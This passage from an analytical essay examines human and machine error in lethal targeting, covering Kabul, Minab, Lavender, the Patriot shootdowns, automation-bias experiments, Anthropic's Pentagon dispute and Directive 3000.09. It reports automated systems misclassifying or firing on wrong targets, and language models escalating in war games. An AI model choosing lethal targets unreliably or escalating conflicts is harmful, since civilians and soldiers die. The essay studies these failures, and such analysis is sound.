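The required level of certainty mattered too. The rules for this strike reportedly required "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians, while many other American strikes required "near certainty". McKenzie said in his briefing that this was "not a rushed strike", but later said that his forces had been under extreme time pressure. Both statements are understandable, because his forces had watched the car for eight hours, yet that was little time to find out who the driver was.

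### An airliner and a false alarm

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas in Iran. The crew mistook it for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew believed it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing.

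In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller uses the case to illustrate two biases. He cites an account of confirmation bias, in which the captain's tentative belief that the aircraft was hostile outweighed the alternative, even though the alternative had occurred to the crew more than once. Elsewhere he attributes the error to undertrust, meaning that people relied too little on a machine. These explanations call for different remedies. A colleague who argues the other side may help against confirmation bias, whereas more trust in the machine helps only if the machine is right.

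On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also doubted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

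Petrov is probably the best example the ICRC could choose. The software matched bright spots to a profile, while Petrov asked what the attack would be for. The software's designers could have written a rule that treated a very small attack as suspicious, but they had not, and Petrov recognised that it was suspicious without one.

But the captain of the Vincennes and the analysts in Kabul also relied on a theory of what the enemy was doing, and theirs was false. Petrov said afterwards that he had been far from sure. An officer who used the same reasoning to dismiss a real attack by a few missiles, perhaps aimed at the Soviet leadership, would have made a terrible mistake. The radar gave Petrov evidence that did not depend on the first report, and the Kabul analysts mostly lacked such evidence.

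### Arkin and Heller on real soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might one day behave better in war than soldiers do. Designers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud people's judgement. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can wait for more information before firing. Arkin cited the Vincennes as an example of people fitting new information into a scenario they already expect. His robots would store the laws of war as constraints, and two people would have to approve any change to them.

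Heller uses such findings to support the objection, which he also makes with Trabucco, that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls his emotions and acts on his judgement. No such person exists, and Heller thinks machines will eventually comply with the law better than real soldiers do.

Heller accepts that human understanding sometimes matters. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He agrees that a person could recognise the game better than a machine if the guns look real and the mother's words are ambiguous. In his more realistic version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, and the children are fifteen. This soldier may still shoot despite being able to understand the scene.

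Heller supports the argument with experiments:

- Operators of the Army's Patriot air defence system judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Misleading information caused more errors if it came early, even when accurate information followed.
- Naval officers judged the threat from aircraft in six simulated scenarios. They neglected how common each type of aircraft was and recalled more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers had the same biases as trainees.
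- Police officers decided whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. Anxiety almost doubled the share of wrong decisions, to nearly 20 percent.

Training does little to remove such biases, according to the research Heller reviews. The experiments show that trained people make predictable errors under pressure, but they cannot show how often soldiers kill the wrong person in war or that a machine would do better.

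A person supervising a weapon has the same weaknesses and may also trust the machine too much or too little. Heller therefore wants to replace human control during an attack with what Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the fighting, when they have time to think, people would choose a lawful target and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

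The Kabul strike supports this proposal only in part. A calm check in advance could have put the aid office on a protected list, but it could not have established that children would be in the courtyard at 4:53 pm. If the same officers had certified a weapon to attack white Corollas that visited the compound, they would have built their mistake into its target profile.

Arkin's point about emotion is also weaker here than on a battlefield. Ahmadi's car posed no danger to the strike cell, whose members feared for the people at the airport. The same fear could affect an unemotional machine's decisions if it led a commander to lower the machine's threshold for an attack.

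### The reply to Heller

Schwarz and Renic (2025), two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replied to Heller's article in the same journal with *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They agree that soldiers are flawed, but accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine, the opposite of the mistake he criticises. They quote the management theorist Stafford Beer's principle that the purpose of a system is what it does, and want both critics and supporters to judge autonomous weapons by their actual performance.

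They are right about some of Heller's evidence. To show that machines recognise objects as well as people do, he cites a Chinese company's figure of 94.78 percent accuracy, but that figure is for sorting photographs of consumer goods. His figure of nearly 95 percent for recognising weapons comes from a promotional video for a security product used in places such as shopping malls. Neither is much evidence of how well a machine would recognise a man in a field when a drone is filming him through smoke.

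Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will outperform soldiers "an article of faith". That was fair, since nobody had run the comparison. But they also wrote that AI is valuable mainly for narrow tasks in closed settings, and the leading models of 2026 can clearly do more than that. Heller thought that giving a machine common sense would probably take artificial general intelligence, which he expected to be decades away, but vision-language models now correctly answer most common-sense questions about ordinary pictures. The gap between machines and people that both sides relied on in their arguments has narrowed, but there is still no fair test of soldiers against weapons.

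### Objections that do not depend on accuracy

If the weapon killed fewer civilians in such a test than human soldiers did, the argument that machines make too many mistakes would fail for that weapon in those conditions, though several other objections would remain.

Schwarz and Renic argue that killing has moral meaning only for people, so a person must make the decision. In their view, programming a weapon in advance, without knowing whom it will strike, is too remote from the killing to count as that decision. Heller answers that the people who choose the kinds of target have decided to kill, and that accepting the objection would mean banning a weapon even if it saved civilian lives. Purves and colleagues, whom Heller quotes, concede that a fall in expected civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh their own moral objection.

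Mercy also doesn't depend on accuracy. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather in full view. They could lawfully have shot him, but they scared him away instead. A perfectly accurate weapon programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have killed him. Heller is unimpressed by such cases, since most soldiers do shoot, and the men's sergeant complained that the German's friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

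Accuracy per attack may also matter less than the number of attacks. If soldiers carry out 100 strikes with a 10 percent error rate, they hit the wrong people 10 times. A weapon that lowers the error rate to 2 percent but enables 1,000 strikes would hit the wrong people 20 times. This is a realistic concern, given Schwarz and Renic's worry that armed forces want these systems for their speed and volume.

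Heller himself is most persuaded by another objection, that democratic governments may go to war more readily if machines reduce the number of soldiers and civilians killed. He rightly adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, but that does not make the effect less harmful.

### How human and machine errors differ

Human and machine errors often have different causes. Stress and expectation misled the analysts in Kabul, while AlexNet classified a bus as an ostrich because thousands of tiny changes to the image added up. But something like expectation can also mislead vision-language models, which tend to describe what a scene usually contains. A model prompted to look for a bomber in a white Corolla might also have misidentified the water containers as explosives.

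Nobody knows which errors are more frequent in war. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how often soldiers identified people correctly. Tests on recorded drone video could measure this for software.

The clearest difference is scale, because copies of the same program fail alike, whereas the Kabul error was confined to a strike on one car. However, people on a team can also fail together. Said interviewed 22 people directly involved, and they had believed the target was a threat. If each had independently had a 20 percent chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that all 22 would miss it would have been under 1 percent. But they shared the same reports and the same theory, so they provided far less protection against error than 22 independent checks would have.

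The American military knew after the 2015 hospital attack that a crew's information could omit protected places, yet the same failure occurred in Kabul. Institutions tend to forget such lessons, whereas a shared software fault is at least easy to correct everywhere once engineers have found it.

People can also explain their decisions. Said's team questioned 29 witnesses under oath and learned, for instance, why a computer bag had seemed significant. Such explanations can be mistaken or self-serving, and investigators cannot rerun the day without the bag to see whether the analysts would still have fired. If a program had made the judgement, investigators could run it again with the bag edited out of the video, provided they had kept the software and the footage. A language model will also give reasons when asked, but these may not match what produced its answer.

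Investigators could question the people involved in the strike, but nobody was held to account. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said found no crime and spoke of an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". McKenzie apologised and accepted full responsibility, and in December 2021 the Pentagon decided to punish nobody. If an autonomous weapon made a similar error, investigators could still ask the people who built, tested and launched it why they had trusted it. Those people would need tests to find out why the weapon had selected that car.

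## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Officials have told reporters that the American military struck the building, which its records still listed as part of a naval base although it had been a school for about ten years. In the Kabul strike, by contrast, analysts had watched their target for eight hours and misread what they saw. American planners in the Iran war were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform made by Palantir, and within days many people blamed AI for the school strike.

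### The building and the strike

The school stood inside the outer walls of a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once belonged to the base. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), satellite images show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances to the school by early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017.

Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) recounts that when news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, the school's staff called parents to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when the missile hit. Airwars, a London group that tracks recent conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13, 26 school staff and five parents. It puts the total between 157 and 168, while some reports give a toll of 182, citing Iranian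 state media.

The United States has not accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." But the public evidence strongly suggests that the United States was responsible. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, as Just Security notes.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to hold American forces responsible for the strike. According to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike next door. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

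### What officials have told reporters

The reasons for the strike are much less certain, because most public information about them comes from anonymous officials. In March, some of these officials described a military inquiry's preliminary findings. They said Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

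The DIA keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the school's entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a software tool that had no link to the target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

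The imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall, the separate entrances and the play area were already there by then, so the age of the imagery cannot be the whole explanation. Either nobody examined it closely, or somebody did and still took the school for a military building.

In July, CNN's sources made a more serious allegation, which Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. They said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had approved strikes anyway for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the warnings were alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If the allegation is true, it supports the UN mission's conclusion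 that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

Other details are hard to reconcile. One of the Post's sources said the target list described the building as a factory, and another said there was an arms depot in the same area. The UN mission wrote that the Americans had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site (The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The location could have come from an old entry and the reason to attack it from a newer report, but no official has confirmed this.

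### The unpublished inquiry

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. It completed the first two within a week, and they indicated that American forces had hit the school. By early July, according to Cohen's sources, commanders had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. An American official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that review.

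Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that this investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has kept it since. O'Connor writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the Pentagon had not released any findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

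### From an image to a target list

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, has grown from recognising objects in drone video into a system for planning strikes, and that a 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland bought the software in November 2026.

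In outline, the process from image to strike works like this:

1. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports.
2. Classifiers search the images for objects such as vehicles and launchers, and give each detection a label and a score.
3. The software combines the detections with other intelligence and displays possible targets on a map.
4. It suggests which targets to attack, gives their coordinates and ranks them by importance. It also helps users choose munitions and calculate fuel.
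5. Legal advisers review the targets, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves them.
6. After the strike, AI tools help to assess the result.

Anthropic's language model, Claude, scanned and summarised documents for Maven, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Decoder reports that Claude had a larger role and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Palantir's technology chief said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

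A building that has been in a database for years can reach the target list without ever being run through a classifier. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Minab compound would have been a target of this kind, selected long in advance. People normally review such targets again in the last day or two before a strike. They can request a program that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but under this procedure they do so only after noticing something odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab.

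The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are about a different task. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Vision models have improved greatly since, but newer figures comparing Maven with human analysts are hard to find. Manson also described an officer who could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

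### Whether the software was at fault

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said in March that people would always decide what to shoot.

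Several officials also doubted that AI was the cause. Some thought the error probably reflected a common human failing in wartime, according to The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. A former senior official told the Washington Post not to assume that Maven was involved, because the site had probably been on a target list already. But O'Connor cites other reports in which officials blamed over-reliance on AI, along with the old intelligence and the ignored warnings. The inquiry has not been published, so nobody outside the government can tell how much each of these contributed.

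Over-reliance would mean that people trusted the machine too much, while dismissing a correct alert would mean that commanders trusted it too little. Both could have happened if the commanders accepted the system's list of targets but ignored its warnings about them.

Lack of understanding is a poor explanation for the error. A program may need only to compare two dates to flag out-of-date intelligence, which it can do without any idea of what a school is. The people who reviewed the site understood what schools are but apparently didn't know that this building was one. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because a simple internet search would have revealed the school. That is plausible for a language model with access to the web and instructions to search it. But if Maven put the school on the list or ranked it, it did so without using such a search.

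Amodei's and Cooper's statements about human decisions could be true with almost any amount of checking. A commander makes the final decision whether they study new images for an hour or approve a list without opening it.

### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose that a system makes 100 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors leaves 2, while one who catches 10 percent leaves 9. A reviewer who checks each recommendation against the same outdated database that produced it may catch none, however careful he or she is. In general,

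errors left = n × e × (1 − c),

where n is the number of recommendations, e the share that are wrong, and c the share of errors the reviewer catches. The table also gives the result for 1,000 recommendations, about the number of targets that the United States and Israel struck on the first day in Iran. The error rates are invented.

| Reviewer | Errors left in 100 recommendations | Errors left in 1,000 recommendations |
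|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors | 2 | 20 |
| Catches 10% of errors | 9 | 90 |
| Uses the same outdated database | Up to 10 | Up to 100 |

Adding reviewers helps little if they all rely on the same information, as the people involved in the Kabul strike did. That would explain how the school in Minab could pass several reviews as a target.

The share of errors a reviewer catches also depends on the type of error. Suppose 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations are visible in the picture, such as a bus labelled as a tank, and the other 4 are buildings whose use has changed without any obvious sign. A careful reviewer who has only the picture might catch 80 percent of the visible errors and none of the changed buildings, which would leave about 5 errors. Tests in which reviewers look for mislabelled vehicles would therefore overestimate how well the same people protect schools and clinics.

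The human fail-safe that Amoroso and colleagues argue for therefore requires a reviewer with independent evidence and time to use it. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what Maven proposes. More staff would allow more time for each target. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours of work, or about 42 people working twelve-hour shifts for a day. A planner who wants 2,000 targets a day has to double the staff or halve the time spent on each target.

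### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly cut the review of each target to seconds. Yuval Abraham described its targeting system, Lavender, in *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender was trained on data about known militants and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It used clues such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

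The officers said a manual check of several hundred names had found Lavender correct about 90 percent of the time. The army then allowed staff to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. He said he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 people would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. With an error rate of 10 percent, 3,700 of them would be wrongly marked. Checking that the target is male removes the women from this group but none of the men, such as police officers, relatives of militants or people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

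The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The 90 percent and 20-second figures come from anonymous officers, and no outsider has been able to check them. The officers' account and the military's could both be partly true, since a rule requiring independent examination does not guarantee that a tired officer carries it out.

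Lavender and Minab involve different errors. The officers described a program that inferred a person's status from indirect signs, so it could be wrong even with up-to-date data. In Minab, the building's status was known, but the information had not reached the people who needed it. Someone looking at a current picture for twenty seconds might have noticed a playground.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

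Some crews have only seconds to decide because an attack may already be on its way. The Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was apparently not working. The Patriot's software classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the classification criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

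Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were ready.

People accepted a wrong label in the Tornado case and had not fully grasped what the system would do next in the F/A-18 case. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That policy makes sense against a real ballistic missile, but Iraq fired few missiles while thousands of allied flights crossed the area, so even a small rate of false classifications was dangerous.

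A crew that believes a missile is coming has no time to get a second opinion. The school in Minab was a fixed building, and delaying the attack by a day would not have put any American crew in that danger.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

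Professionals do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
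| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had independent evidence because they could see the scan themselves. If military reviewers caught wrong recommendations at the same rates, about 8 of every 10 errors would get past inexperienced reviewers, and between 5 and 6 would get past very experienced ones. Reviewing scans differs from reviewing target folders, but these detection rates are far below 80 percent.

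Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied something closer to a targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw aerial pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures without its mark, and had to remember which it showed and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave them advice that was actually random. When the advice contradicted their judgement, participants changed their minds in more than half of the cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 percent. The effect was probably so strong because they had only a fading memory to weigh against the advice.

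People don't always trust machines too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment of this kind, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After their first answer, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The experiment varied how confident or well tested the analyst or system was said to be.

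The people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and participants' confidence also mattered. The findings on knowledge suggest that a short introduction to AI could make some operators worse reviewers than no training. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake or commander waiting for an answer.

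None of these experiments reproduces the error in Minab, because their participants could have found the right answer by relying on their own eyes, instruments or memory. Even a reviewer without automation bias would have approved the school as a target if the old entry was the only evidence on the screen.

### Checks that could have found the school

The military could use software to compare current and old satellite images of every fixed target, without waiting for a person to notice something odd. If the software flagged 5 percent of 1,000 sites, analysts would have 50 to re-examine. At half an hour each, that is 25 hours of work, which a few people could do in a day. The wall and the play area in Minab are the kind of change the software would be meant to detect, provided the older image was from before 2015. If it was from 2019, the comparison might have found no important change, and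 only checking again what the building was would have helped. A web search could have shown that it was a school, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

An alert about old intelligence could also block approval until someone has checked the site again. Commanders could not then dismiss the alert to save time, though they could still press their staff to rush the check.

A reliable list of protected places would have been another safeguard, as in Kabul. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that its no-strike lists were known to be out of date. The office was updating them until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for their AI tools to include features that prevent such harm, so they do not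 get them.

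## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over reliability

Two days before the Minab strike, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The company already supplied Claude to the American military for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and the military reportedly also used it within Maven. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "Today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." Frontier systems are the most capable models of their time, and the Department of War is a second name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025.

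### What Amodei argued

Amodei objected to such weapons only because he thought today's models would put American troops and civilians at risk. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

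He also argued that, without proper oversight, nobody can rely on these weapons to show "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". He said they would need guardrails that do not exist yet.

Amodei refused one other use, mass surveillance of Americans, because he considers it incompatible with democratic values. More capable AI makes such surveillance worse, since it can assemble scattered data into a full picture of anyone's life. Better models would therefore strengthen his case against surveillance, even though they would weaken his case against autonomous weapons.

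Amodei's statement includes no test results and no threshold for an acceptable error rate. There is reason to take him seriously, because he has seen more of his models' failures than outsiders have and he was risking a large customer. Later evidence also supports his view. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than those he was writing about, was far from consistently right on Humanity's First Exam. But the exam tests everyday puzzles, and OpenAI's best model did much better.

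Amodei's comparison with professional troops is weaker. Heller would object that it describes soldiers at their best, and the analysts in Kabul were trained professionals too. Amodei did not address whether a weapon should be held to the standard of a good soldier or an average one, which is a separate question from how reliable the weapon is.

### The Pentagon's position

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

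The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He said a company's restrictions could jeopardise critical operations and endanger troops, and that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions (NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*). Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may rule out some uses of its product in advance.

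On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei had found it contradictory to treat Claude as both a danger and a necessity, because the government was also threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the state.

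### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).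 Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to use in a weapon, and the outcome of the dispute will not change how reliable Anthropic's models are.

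### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has its own rules on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

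This does not mean a person must approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that human judgement can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use one. A commander might meet the standard by sending a weapon to attack tanks in a particular stretch of desert for two hours, without seeing any of them. The government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because a ship under missile attack and a drone searching for trucks near a town call for different amounts of judgement.

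Parnell's denial is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The desert weapon would count as involving human judgement under the directive, but once launched it would select and attack targets by itself, which Anthropic refused to support. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, because it is only a policy, whereas it would need Anthropic's consent to change a limit in a contract.

Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the directive demands realistic tests of both hardware and software. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that:

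- The weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The Marines under the cardboard box were a test of this kind.
- It completes its attacks within the time and area its users intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks an operator.
- It is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences.

The controls must also make clear to trained operators what the system will do and what they have to do themselves. The Patriot crew whose launchers fired on the F/A-18 in 2003 lacked that clarity.

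The directive sets no acceptable error rate, but showing that a weapon meets a strict limit would take thousands of trials. Suppose the Pentagon wants to show that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 decisions. A weapon that errs exactly that often has a 0.999ⁿ probability of completing n independent trials without a mistake, which is about 5 percent for 3,000 trials. The Pentagon would therefore need about 3,000 flawless trials to be 95 percent confident, and about 30,000 for a limit of one error in 10,000. The trials would also have to resemble battlefield conditions. The directive requires further testing when a system changes, and AI companies replace their leading models every few months.

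In addition to the tests, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, it needs their approval again. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

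### Weapons the review does not reach

The senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It is also not required for supervised defences that protect bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects.

The limits of such a group can be unclear. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that a person has still selected the targets, and whether the swarm needed the senior review depends on that.

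The directive covers only weapons, so it apparently excludes software that just proposes targets to people, as Maven does, although acting on a wrong proposal can kill as many people as a wrong decision by a drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests treating the whole process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

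### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A revised text may exist, but none seems to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the policy. By law, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days.

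Trump's national security AI memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems. It requires the government to ensure that no company can, without federal knowledge and approval, disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see this as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

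Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. In a letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and warned that a foreign adversary might provoke such attacks by manipulating hastily fielded systems (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

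### War games with language models

Researchers have tested the military judgement of language models mainly in war games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices. Both summaries come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London reports a longer experiment with newer models.

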